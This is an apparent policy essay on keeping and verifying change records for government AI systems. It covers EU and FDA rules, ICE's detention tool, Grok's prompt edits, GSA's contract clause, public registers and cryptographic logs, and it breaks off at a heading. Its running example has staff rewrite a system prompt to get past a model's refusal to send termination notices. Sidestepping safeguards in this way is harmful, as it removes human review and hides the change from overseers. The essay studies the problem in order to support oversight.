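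### How the EU defines a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act combines a purpose test with a test of legal compliance. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, policing and border control. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

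*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) sets out the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change made after the system enters the market or service that the provider's initial assessment had "not foreseen or planned", and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The provider must then reassess the system, and under the European Commission's *Article 43* this applies even if the same user keeps using it. Schnurr explains that an outside party that makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. An agency could acquire those duties by altering a system it had bought.

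If the invented agency were in Europe and its system counted as high-risk, Tuesday's edit would probably be a substantial modification. The two sentences removed a check that a human had reviewed each file, and human oversight is one of the requirements. But the edit would fall outside the definition if the provider had foreseen it in the original assessment. A provider that wrote in advance that customers may "update the prompt to reflect local review arrangements" could fairly argue that it had foreseen the edit.

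Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw that first assessment. In his example, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using controls the provider supplied. It alters no code and adds no training data, yet different people get interviews. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider wrote down beforehand. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

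The Act applies the same approach to systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes that such a system makes to itself are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that they list typical changes, including revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and new arrangements for human oversight, with examples of changes that count and changes that don't. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties for uses such as policing and border management now apply only from 2 December 2027, which leaves some time for the guidelines. Those duties would not cover a European dispute like the Pentagon's, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*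 shows.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also compares a change with an earlier plan, but here the regulator reviews the plan. A company that sells a medical device containing AI normally needs a new marketing application for a significant change. It can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

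Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA updated the guidance in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also uses a flowchart and worked examples to explain when a change still needs a new submission.

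This arrangement suits software that changes often, and an agency could copy most of it. A plan for the benefits system might let staff edit addresses, opening hours and payment rates freely, and switch to a new version of the model if its refusal rate on the overseer's test set stays within five points of the original. Any edit that mentions reviews, or that affects a request the system has refused, would fall outside the plan and need a report, so the administrator would know when she had to file one.

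The weak point of a plan that permits changes in advance is its wording. A reviewer who approves "changes to improve completion of user tasks" has also approved removing refusals, since a refusal is an uncompleted task. Medical reviewers can compare a device's results with what later happened to patients, but a benefits agency has no equally settled way to measure whether its system refuses the right things. Its overseer would therefore have to argue about what belongs in the test set before discussing any change.

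### The immigration agency's detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has long used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise officers on whether to detain the people they arrest. It is much simpler than a language model. It weighs factors such as criminal history, employment and the likelihood of fleeing, and the officer can accept or override its recommendation.

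In June 2018 Reuters reported that in 2017 ICE had removed the tool's recommendation to release people. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke confirmed this. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes him as saying that ICE made the change to align its processes with the President's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement.

Accounts differ on what the tool could still recommend. According to the court's summary in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the complaint in that later lawsuit alleged that ICE had removed the option of bond from 2015 and release without bond in mid-2017, leaving only "detention without bond". In its description of the case, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) said the tool could also refer a decision to a supervisor. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that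 Bourke maintained the tool could still advise on eligibility for bond and that officers always made the final decision.

Strictly, this was not a substitution, because the tool had never refused a detention. But before the change, an officer who wanted to detain someone the tool recommended releasing had to overrule it, and afterward there was no such recommendation to overrule. The recommendation had worked as a warning, which is a kind of safety setting, and a reporting rule limited to refusals would have let ICE remove it without telling anyone. It makes more sense for the rule to cover any change that weakens a safety setting.

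A component test would have caught the edit on the day ICE made it, but a purpose test probably would have missed it. ICE would have written the tool's purpose in any register, and could have put "supports custody decisions", which was true in both years. The purpose had arguably changed, because *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a University of Maryland report, says the original aim was to detain only people who posed a serious enough risk.

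The behavioural evidence was strong. An analysis of ICE data for the lawsuit found that the New York office released about 30 to 40% of people in 2013 and 2014, and about 1 to 2% in 2018 and 2019, according to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). By the formula above, about 17 cases from each period would be enough to detect a drop from 35% to 1.5%. Nationally, ICE's detentions of immigrants with no criminal history tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017, according to the news report quoted in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a suit for records.

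These figures do not isolate the effect of the tool. ICE was arresting more people without convictions at the time, and the plaintiffs said that the New York office had also adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. In 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein found it substantially likely that they could prove the policy existed, and ordered a preliminary injunction. The rise in detention rates helped persuade him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. His order came nearly three years after the change to the tool. The NYCLU had to sue to get the data, and *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first to make the tool's method public.

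A change record in 2017 would have given the date, the missing recommendation and ICE's stated reason, all of which Bourke was willing to tell a reporter a year later. It would not have recorded an instruction to officers to ignore the tool. The Maryland report found that officers in the New York area detained people even when the tool rated them low-risk, and testing the software alone would not reveal that.

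### Grok's prompt changes

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Users noticed, and xAI fixed the problem within hours.

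Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company called the modification unauthorised and said whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. It promised stricter checks on edits, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a visible history of changes.

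Grok was a consumer product in this episode, and the May edit was not a substitution, because it made the chatbot volunteer a claim rather than perform a task it had refused. A similar edit would still be alarming in a government system. The edit changed neither Grok's purpose nor what it refused to do, so a test of refusals would not have detected it. A behavioural test would have caught it only by asking about ordinary subjects and checking whether the answers mentioned South Africa, and few people would have thought of that in advance.

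Only the component test reliably covers this edit, and only if the record does not depend on the person making the change. Someone who evades a review is unlikely to report the change afterwards. Software that automatically saves every version of the prompt would have recorded the text before and after the edit, the time, and probably the account that made it. xAI did not explain how the person had gained such access or why the change at first went unnoticed, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

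Publishing Grok's prompt let outsiders read it but did not prevent further trouble. Later in 2025, xAI reversed another set of prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, according to the headline of The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A published prompt also leaves out the weights, filters and routing, and readers have to trust that the text on GitHub is the one the chatbot is using.

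## Change records and version registers

When xAI put Grok's prompt on GitHub, outsiders could see each edit and the full text as of any date. An overseer of a government system needs both for the whole configuration, not only the prompt. A change record is an entry showing what changed, when, who changed it, on whose authority and why. A version register is a maintained list of the configuration running in each use, now and on each past date.

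Suppose one of the 4,000 claimants, who has a letter dated Wednesday, appeals two years later. If the agency kept only change records, her lawyer has to work out which configuration wrote the letter by starting from one he knows and applying every later edit in sequence. A single missing edit makes the answer wrong. If the agency kept only a register, he can see that version 42 wrote the letter and that version 41 ran until Tuesday afternoon, but not who wanted version 42 or that version 41 had refused the job.

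Keeping both change records and a version register also makes omissions easier to find. If Wednesday's configuration differs from Monday's by more than the recorded edits, someone made a change without recording it.

The register needs a separate row for each use of a model, since six offices may run the same model with six different prompts. It also has to cover updates that the developer makes without announcing them. The agency has no edit of its own to record in these cases, but it can enter the date the answers changed if it tests the system often enough to notice.

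### A sample entry

A full and honest entry for Tuesday's edit at the benefits agency might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Letters to disability benefit claimants |
| Versions | 41 until Tuesday 15:10, then 42 |
| Part changed | System prompt only |
| Exact change | Two added sentences: reviews now take place elsewhere, and the system should stop checking for them |
| Made by | The administrator, from her own account |
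| Ordered by | The manager of the payments unit, by email |
| Authority | The unit's general permission to edit its prompts |
| Stated reason | "Reviews have moved to another system" |
| Evidence for the reason | None attached |
| Effect on safety settings | Removes a check for human review |
| Recent refusals | Monday 10:20: the system declined to write 4,000 termination notices because the files showed no reviews |
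| Test on the refused request | Version 41 refused 20 times out of 20; version 42 never refused |
| Wider test | Version 41 refused 612 of 680 requests; version 42 refused 602 |
| Old version | Stored in a form that still runs |

The software that manages the prompt can fill in most of the change record automatically, including the added text, the time and the account. People have to supply the name of whoever ordered the edit and the reason for it, so those fields are the most open to error or invention.

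The link to recent refusals is probably the most valuable field. The edit barely changes the wider test's overall results, but it looks like a way around Monday's refusal when the two are seen together. If the administrator had made the edit before any refusal, this field would be empty, and a reader would need the wider test's results for each kind of task.

The field might also affect Tuesday's edit. If the form shows the administrator Monday's refusal before she can save the edit, she can ask the manager about it or decline to make the change, which would put a person back at a point where the agency had stopped needing one.

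Refusal records raise a privacy problem because they contain whatever officials pasted into their requests. Monday's request covered 4,000 people's files. The entry should link to the refusal record without copying it, so that an auditor can read the entry without seeing anyone's medical history.

Few edits need all these fields. A correction to the opening hours needs only the fields that software fills in. If the agency required a reason and two tests for every edit, staff would soon enter a stock phrase such as "routine update" instead of the actual reason.

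### What federal security rules require

Federal agencies have kept records of this kind for about two decades, for security reasons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from which civilian agencies must select. Its controls require an agency to maintain a baseline, which is an approved description of what a system consists of, and to update it as the system changes. Where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, the agency must also review each proposed change of a type it has chosen to control, approve or reject it, document the decision and keep the record for a period it sets. It must also keep earlier baselines so that staff can return to them.

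An agency that applied these controls to an AI system's whole configuration would already have change records and something close to a version register. But the agency decides which types of change to control. It can treat a system prompt as part of the configuration or as content that staff routinely edit, like the text of a web page. Reviewers look for effects on security and privacy. Tuesday's two sentences expose no data and give intruders no access, so a reviewer could approve them in good faith without asking whether they make the system stop refusing something.

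Still, this may be the easiest place to add a duty, because doing so would need no new office and probably no new law. National security systems use the same catalogue under a separate instruction, so it covers the defence and intelligence agencies that the public inventories leave out. Inspectors general already evaluate their agencies' information security every year, including configuration management. The government could direct agencies to treat prompts, filters and routing as controlled configuration, and direct reviewers to note any effect on refusals.

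Cloud services also come under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of commercial cloud products that agencies use. Providers have to report significant changes, but under a process introduced in 2025 they can make most of them without waiting for approval. Routine maintenance needs no notice. Providers report "adaptive" changes, which adjust what already exists, within ten business days of finishing them, and announce "transformative" changes, such as a major new function, 30 business days before starting them. A provider that replaced the model behind a government chatbot might well have to notify its agency customers. An agency that edited its own prompt on the same service would not have to report the change, because FedRAMP covers what the provider offers and leaves customers to manage their own settings.

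OMB's April 2025 memo by Vought, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, write an impact assessment and monitor the system afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, which would probably include the benefits system. An agency that took the monitoring seriously would retest after Tuesday's edit. The memo lets the agency decide how to document the edit.

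Under M-26-04, the December 2025 memo on buying language models, agencies collect information about a model mainly when they buy it. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), agencies must get enough information from each vendor to judge whether a model meets the administration's principles of truthfulness and neutrality, and they had until March 2026 to add this requirement to their purchasing policies. By December, 43 agencies had signed up for cheap AI contracts arranged by the General Services Administration (GSA), some at a dollar or less for an enterprise licence. The records from such a purchase describe the model as the vendor sold it, so after a year of updates they may describe a version the agency no longer uses.

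### GSA's contract clause

The most detailed US rule on reporting changes to AI is a GSA contract clause. GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft in the context of that "very public breakup". GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), took comments until 3 August, and issued the clause on 28 September.

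The clause is in force, but GSA has not yet made it a formal regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that GSA's purchasing staff must follow a class deviation until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulation. New solicitations have had to include the clause since 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, and GSA has given no dates for the formal rulemaking.

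Koses also writes that GSA does not expect to post marked-up texts showing what it changed in each part of its purchasing regulation. He encourages readers to compare the old and new wording with AI tools. His memo does include a table showing when each part takes effect, which serves as a register of versions.

The clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It excludes AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office, and it covers only GSA's procurements, not contracts the Pentagon signs for itself.

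The rules on changes moved less between the three versions than the rest of the clause did.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or replacing a model | 30 days' notice of a planned material change | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Weakened guardrails | Notice within 7 days of identifying the change | The same | The same, but only for a "material change" |
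| New versions and retirement of old ones | Reasonable effort to let the agency try the successor first, for 30 days (15 for minor versions) | Reasonable efforts | Notice within 5 business days of hearing from the provider, and best efforts to give access to the successor |
| Logs | Count as government data | Count as government data | Fall outside the definition of data outputs |
| Government's right to suspend the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

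The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated refusals very differently from the later versions. It barred systems from refusing a task on the basis of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A contractor whose system refused because of a vendor's policy would therefore have changed the prompt, the filters or the routing, where changes are quickest to make and hardest for outsiders to see. The draft also required contractors to report any change that weakened a guardrail, so a contractor could have had to remove a refusal and then report the removal.

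GSA dropped the ban on refusals from its proposed AI clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the revised draft also removed the government's licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and limited use to the purposes in the contract. According to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the draft retitled the section on changes from "change management" to "Change Notification". The new title is more accurate because the section gives the government notice of a change but no power to approve it, although the government can still stop using the model if it dislikes a change.

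A contractor gives the 30-day notice before a change but can give the seven-day notice afterwards. For the benefits agency, switching to a rival model would require advance notice, while Tuesday's two sentences fit more naturally under the rule on weakened guardrails. If the contractor typed them and recognised their effect at once, it would have until the following Tuesday to report them, by which time the letters would have been in the post for six days. The seven days run only from when the contractor identifies the effect, so a contractor that never tests for lost refusals may never have anything to report. A contractor may need to make some changes quickly, such as closing a security hole within the hour, and the clause has separate rules for emergencies, but removing a check on human review is not an emergency.

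The wording also became looser. The June draft covered any change that weakened guardrails. FedScoop quotes the September clause as covering a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers worse. A contractor can now decide that an edit was too small to count as a material change before considering its effect on guardrails.

The treatment of logs may matter more than the deadlines. Refusals are responses, which belong to the government in all three versions. But a refusal record is also a log, with times and accounts, and Mondaq's comparison shows that GSA removed logs and metadata from its definition of data outputs in September. The government will have to rely more on the audit trail that the clause requires, which MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes as a summary of the steps that the system records when it reasons,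 retrieves documents or acts as an agent. The March draft had asked for more, including each routing decision and the reason for it, which would have shown an overseer when a router began sending termination notices to a more compliant model.

When a contract ends, contractors must permanently delete government data and anything they built specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This protects citizens' data from a company that no longer works for the government, but it also destroys the old configuration, which an overseer needs to test what the system used to refuse. An agency that switches contractors after a refusal could lose the refusing version by following the standard procedure. Legal 500 advises contractors to resolve conflicts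 with record-keeping duties in advance. An overseer would want the agency to keep a copy or place one with a third party.

### Industry's objections

Contractors objected that they could not report changes they did not know about. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on someone else's model. They cannot make the developer warn them of a change and will often learn of it only if the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures. It added that the big developers sell on standard terms and do not sign special assurances for individual contracts.

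PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass duties on to the developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers may not know that a federal contractor is using their model. PSC also asked for a phased timetable and warned about the cost of compliance.

GSA relaxed some of its requirements. FedScoop reports that the September clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and calls for the main contractor's "best efforts" in vetting them. But Legal 500 warns that a contractor may still have to meet the requirements even when it does not control the underlying model.

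The Coalition's complaint is convincing for weights and for filters that the developer runs, but much less so for the system prompt. The Coalition says in the same comments that a contractor can document its own work, including "prompt configuration", checks on document retrieval and samples of the output. A contractor can change these parts in an afternoon to get around a refusal. GSA could reasonably excuse a contractor for missing an unannounced update by the developer and still require a complete log of the contractor's own edits.

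A contractor can detect a large drop in refusals without waiting for release notes by sending the model the same few dozen requests every week. Under the Coalition's proposed wording, a contractor could skip this test because it would have to act only on what the developer had disclosed.

Contractors have their own reasons to keep refusal records. In July 2026, Pullin and colleagues advised clients to document cases where commercial models decline queries relevant to government work, so that contractors would have evidence for their comments to GSA and a defence if the government later complained about the model. A log kept to show that a model refused too much would show equally well when it stopped refusing.

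### Changes that the agency makes or orders

The contractor sends these notices to the contracting officer, who signs and manages the contract. That officer works for GSA or the agency that placed the order, and so is not an outside overseer. The March draft did not require the officer to forward notices to an inspector general or anyone else, and neither Legal 500 nor Mondaq describes such a duty in the September clause.

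The clause is even less help with changes that the agency makes itself. The March draft required only the contractor and its suppliers to report changes, so an administrator who typed the two sentences herself would not have had to report the change. If she had asked the contractor to type them, the contractor would arguably have had to notify the contracting officer, who works for the same agency that ordered the change.

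Even that notice could be useful later. Both drafts required the notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any harmful effects. GAO or an inspector general could find the notice in the contract file, if they knew to look there. But a contractor that wants its contract renewed will probably write only "at the customer's request."

The drafts also made it harder for a contractor to notice what an agency had done. They counted system prompts as government data, and the March draft required contractors to keep their "eyes off" such data except where they needed to see it to provide the service or respond to an incident. This rule is sensible for a system full of medical files, but it might also bar a company hosting the benefits system from reading the agency's prompt.

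GSA did consider misuse of prompts, but by vendors. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft listed system prompts and fine-tuning among the ways someone might slip "ideological dogma" into a model. Much of the public argument concerned that provision, and in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* a procurement scholar celebrates that it has nearly disappeared. In the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers had also worried about the vendor.

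A contract could require the agency to tell the vendor when it changes the prompt or switches off a filter. Under such a contract, Anthropic would have learned if somebody had used a prompt to get around its two limits. But only the vendor could enforce such a promise, and few vendors will sue a customer as large as the federal government. The Pentagon would also object that this gives a company a view into its operations. OMB or Congress would avoid both problems by imposing a duty on the agency directly.

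The September clause may even make substitution easier, because the government can now suspend a model at any time without citing a performance problem. An agency should be free to stop using a product it dislikes, but a suspension right after the model has refused something is the event an overseer would most want to see in a register.

### What public registers record

Several governments publish lists of the AI they use, and version histories would be a natural addition. However, the lists describe uses, and most do not include configurations.

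US agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses once a year. An entry typically gives the purpose, the stage of development and whether the agency built or bought the system. It does not have to include the system prompt or past versions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the Pentagon's move from Claude to ChatGPT would not have appeared there. An annual inventory can also miss temporary changes. If the administrator adds her two sentences in March and removes them in November, the inventory can be accurate in both years without recording either change.

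The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems. Providers must register a system before they sell it or put it into use, and public authorities must register their use of it. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. The database leaves out military systems, which the Act exempts.

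A database entry identifies the system, its provider and its intended purpose. The provider has to keep the entry up to date, but updating replaces old information, so the database does not by itself create a history. The Act also requires technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years and shows to authorities on request. In it, the provider must identify the version, explain how it relates to earlier ones and describe relevant changes it made. European regulators can therefore get something like a set of change records, but they have to know which provider to ask. If an agency rewrites its own prompt, the provider's documentation may not include the change.

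Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for more technical detail than the US inventories do. Central government departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The template includes a field for the model's version, which is useful when the record is published. To serve as a register, the record would also need to date each later change, keep the earlier entries, and cover the prompt as well as the model.

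The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, covers municipalities as well as ministries. Entries describe in plain language an algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the role of human staff and the dates of its use. The dates would show that an agency had replaced one system with another, but not that it had changed a system that stayed in use.

Canada comes closest to requiring departments to keep version records. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish an impact assessment for each automated decision system and to update it when the system's functionality or scope changes. For proprietary software, the directive also required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of the components, and to keep the right to test them in an audit or investigation. The government wrote these terms in 2019 for software it could hold on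 its own computers. Developers of leading closed models are unlikely to hand over each version of their weights, but a department could still keep every version of its own prompts and filter settings. Canada's separate AI register, launched in November 2025 with about 400 systems, lists uses, like the American one.

| Register | Main gap in coverage | Version information |
|---|---|---|
| US inventories | Defence and intelligence | None required |
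| EU database | Defence excluded; police and border systems in a non-public section | Current entry only; the provider keeps the history |
| British records | National security exemptions | A field for the model's version |
| Dutch register | Agencies have largely chosen what to enter | Dates of use |
| Canadian assessments and register | Assessments cover only automated decisions | Departments are to keep released versions of components |

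### How accurate the lists are

Agencies have struggled to produce even these simple lists. In its December 2023 review, GAO examined the AI inventories of 23 agencies. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, but only five of those twenty had submitted complete information. The other fifteen had gaps or errors, such as missing entries for the stage of development, and two had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. GAO recommended corrections to the inventories that year, among other changes.

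In February 2024, a narrower GAO review of the Department of Homeland Security found a similar problem. The department had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but one was not AI. Officials had no procedure for checking whether an entry belonged on the list.

GAO reported in July 2025 that the inventories at eleven agencies had also grown, from 571 AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which has system prompts, rose from 32 to 282. Better reporting may explain part of the rise. If each of those 282 uses had two prompt edits a week, they alone would generate about 29,000 change records a year.

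Omissions are worse in the Netherlands, where the register was largely voluntary. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, about 5% of which were in the public register. Many of the rest were experiments or internal tools, which there is less reason to list publicly. Britain made its standard mandatory for central departments in 2024 but had only 33 published records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

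These figures come from lists that people compile by hand, sometimes months after the event. A version register can be filled in automatically, because the software that runs a system has to load a particular prompt and call a particular model, and can log both each time. That would fix stale and half-complete entries, but it wouldn't catch systems that nobody registered. Unregistered systems are the larger failure in the Dutch figures, and not registering a system is the obvious way for a manager to avoid the register.

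Purchasing records could help to find such systems. Both of GSA's drafts required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used on a contract. The March draft set a deadline of 30 days after the award, while the June draft allowed 120 days from the start of work unless the contract set another date. The Coalition objected that the June wording also covered models only "made available" to staff, which could give the contracting officer a long list of irrelevant names. An auditor could compare even a shorter list with the agency's own inventory and ask about any system missing from the inventory. An open-weight model that the agency's engineers had downloaded for free would appear in neither.

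## How overseers can check that a record is true

The sample entry for Tuesday's edit was written as an honest agency would write it. A real entry might be false from the start, for instance by attributing letters written by version 42 to version 41. The agency might also record the edit accurately and then alter the entry two years later, when a claimant's lawyer asks to see it, or it might never record the edit. Cryptographic records mostly protect against later alteration, but an administrator who wants to hide an edit will usually find it easier not to record it.

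| Method | Problem it can reveal | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | An entry that identifies the wrong file | The file, and a trusted hash of it |
| Signature | An entry that someone forged or altered after signing | The signer's public key |
| Append-only log | An entry that someone altered or deleted later | A summary of the log from an earlier date |
| Hardware attestation | A false entry or an unrecorded change, on the machine tested | Suitable chips and the operator's cooperation |
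| Tests from outside | A running model that differs from the registered one | A reference copy of the registered model |
| Comparison with other evidence | A change or a use that nobody entered | Letters, bills, or a view of staff at work |

### Hashes of the weights and the prompt

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a string of 64 letters and digits from a file of any size, from two sentences to hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

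When the benefits agency registers version 41, its software can hash the weights, the prompt and each filter's settings separately. It then lists these hashes in a short file and hashes that file too, which gives one fingerprint for the whole configuration. Two years later, the inspector general can ask for the stored files, hash them on her own computer and compare the results with the registered hashes. If only the prompt's hash differs, she knows to ask about the prompt.

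A developer can publish a hash of a model's weights without revealing anything useful about them. Publishing a hash of a short prompt is less safe, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and see whether it matches. Developers usually prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and giving that number only to the overseer.

A hash doesn't show whether a change matters, because a correction to the opening hours alters it as completely as the administrator's two sentences do. When the developer hosts the model on its own servers, the agency also can't hash the weights itself and has to rely on the hash the developer supplies.

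### How Texas checks its voting machines

Election officials already compare installed software with an approved version in this way. A testing laboratory generates the trusted hashes for voting software during federal certification, according to training slides from the Texas Secretary of State. In an advisory to counties, the Texas Secretary of State (2022) tells officials to compare the trusted hashes with hashes from their own system and a representative sample of its equipment. The test succeeds only if the hashes are identical.

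Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* describes how counties checked the software on machines from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US voting machine maker. They copied the software from a machine onto one USB drive and put the trusted hash on another. A computer that they did not use for elections then compared the two.

In 2020 Brian Mechler, an engineer examining the equipment for the state, forgot to load the trusted hash. The comparison program gave an error message, but ES&S's script for reporting the result still reported a match. Mechler found the same fault with every ES&S model he tested. In 2008 GAO had advised the federal Election Assistance Commission to test such tools, but four years later it found that the commission had no plans to do so.

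Appel and Greenhalgh report in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that ES&S told its technicians to make reference, or "golden", hashes from the first installation and compare later hashes with them. This method detects later changes but can't show whether the first installation was correct. An AI register would have the same problem if the agency made its reference hash from the system it was already running, instead of getting one from the developer or a test laboratory.

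It also matters who runs the check. Texas officials complained that ES&S employees sometimes ran the hash check on software they had installed themselves. The company replied that its technicians confirm they have installed the certified version, but leave the hash check to the counties. According to Zero Day, Greenhalgh's organisation, Free Speech For People, found an ES&S contract with one county that voided the warranty unless ES&S did the acceptance testing. The Texas Election Code's *Acceptance Testing* now makes the county's custodian of election records responsible for tests on a newly delivered system.

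Despite these faults, the hashes did expose a problem. Examiners discovered that ES&S had installed updates on some touchscreen machines by an uncertified method, and that the software did not match the certified version, according to the news site WhoWhatWhy. ES&S blamed a small image file containing a copyright date and told counties to ignore the mismatch. The federal laboratories agreed that it was harmless, and a few weeks before the 2020 election, officials allowed the machines to be used. But as the legal director of the Secretary of State's office pointed out, a county could not tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one. An agency that updates its filters every week would soon get used to ignoring mismatches too, unless each approved change also updated the trusted hash.

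A check can also cover too little. Watson examined a system from another manufacturer, Hart, and explains that its program hashes only executable files. A similar check on the benefits agency's system would miss Tuesday's edit to the system prompt, because the prompt is text, not an executable file.

Appel and Greenhalgh's more basic objection is that a hacker who can corrupt the voting software can also corrupt the program that reports its hash. They therefore want officials to audit paper ballots by hand, whether or not the hashes match. At the benefits agency, the letters are the closest equivalent to paper ballots, because an auditor can count and read them without trusting the computer that produced them.

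### Signed entries and append-only logs

A digital signature links an entry to whoever controls a private key. The administrator has a private key, perhaps on her staff card, and a matching public key that anyone can look up. Her computer hashes the entry and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry, and the check will fail if someone has changed even a word.

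The signature does not prove that the cardholder signed the entry herself, since a colleague may have borrowed her card. She can also sign a false statement. The agency might also get her to sign a new version of the entry later and backdate it. To detect that, an overseer needs evidence of what the log contained on the original date.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, provides this evidence without handing over the whole log. The agency's software hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

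$$\text{parent} = H(\text{left} \parallel \text{right})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that one hash follows the other. The software then pairs up the results and repeats the process until only one hash, the root, remains. Eight entries produce four hashes at the next level, then two, then the root. The agency sends the root to the inspector general every night, and she can store it without seeing anyone's medical history.

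Suppose that in March someone rewrites the stated reason for Tuesday's edit. That changes the entry's hash, which changes each hash above it, up to the root. The root then no longer matches the one the inspector general has on file.

The tree also makes it easy to prove that a particular entry is in the log. A log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries has 20 levels of pairing. If a claimant's lawyer has the entry for version 42 and that night's root, the agency needs to give him only 20 more hashes, one for the neighbour at each level. He hashes the entry, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues upward. After 20 steps, the result should match the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and he learns nothing from them about the other entries. At the estimated 29,000 or so change records a year given earlier for eleven agencies, the log would take about 36 years to reach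 this size.

The root also changes whenever the agency adds a legitimate entry, so the agency can supply another short set of hashes to show that the new tree still contains all of the old one. The agency could keep two logs and show a different one to each overseer, but the inspector general and GAO would discover this by comparing their roots for the same night. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this design to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

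An agency can still rewrite an entry before it sends the root hash. More seriously, the log will preserve an entry that was false from the start, and it won't show a change to a model or safety setting that nobody recorded.

### Attestation by the hardware

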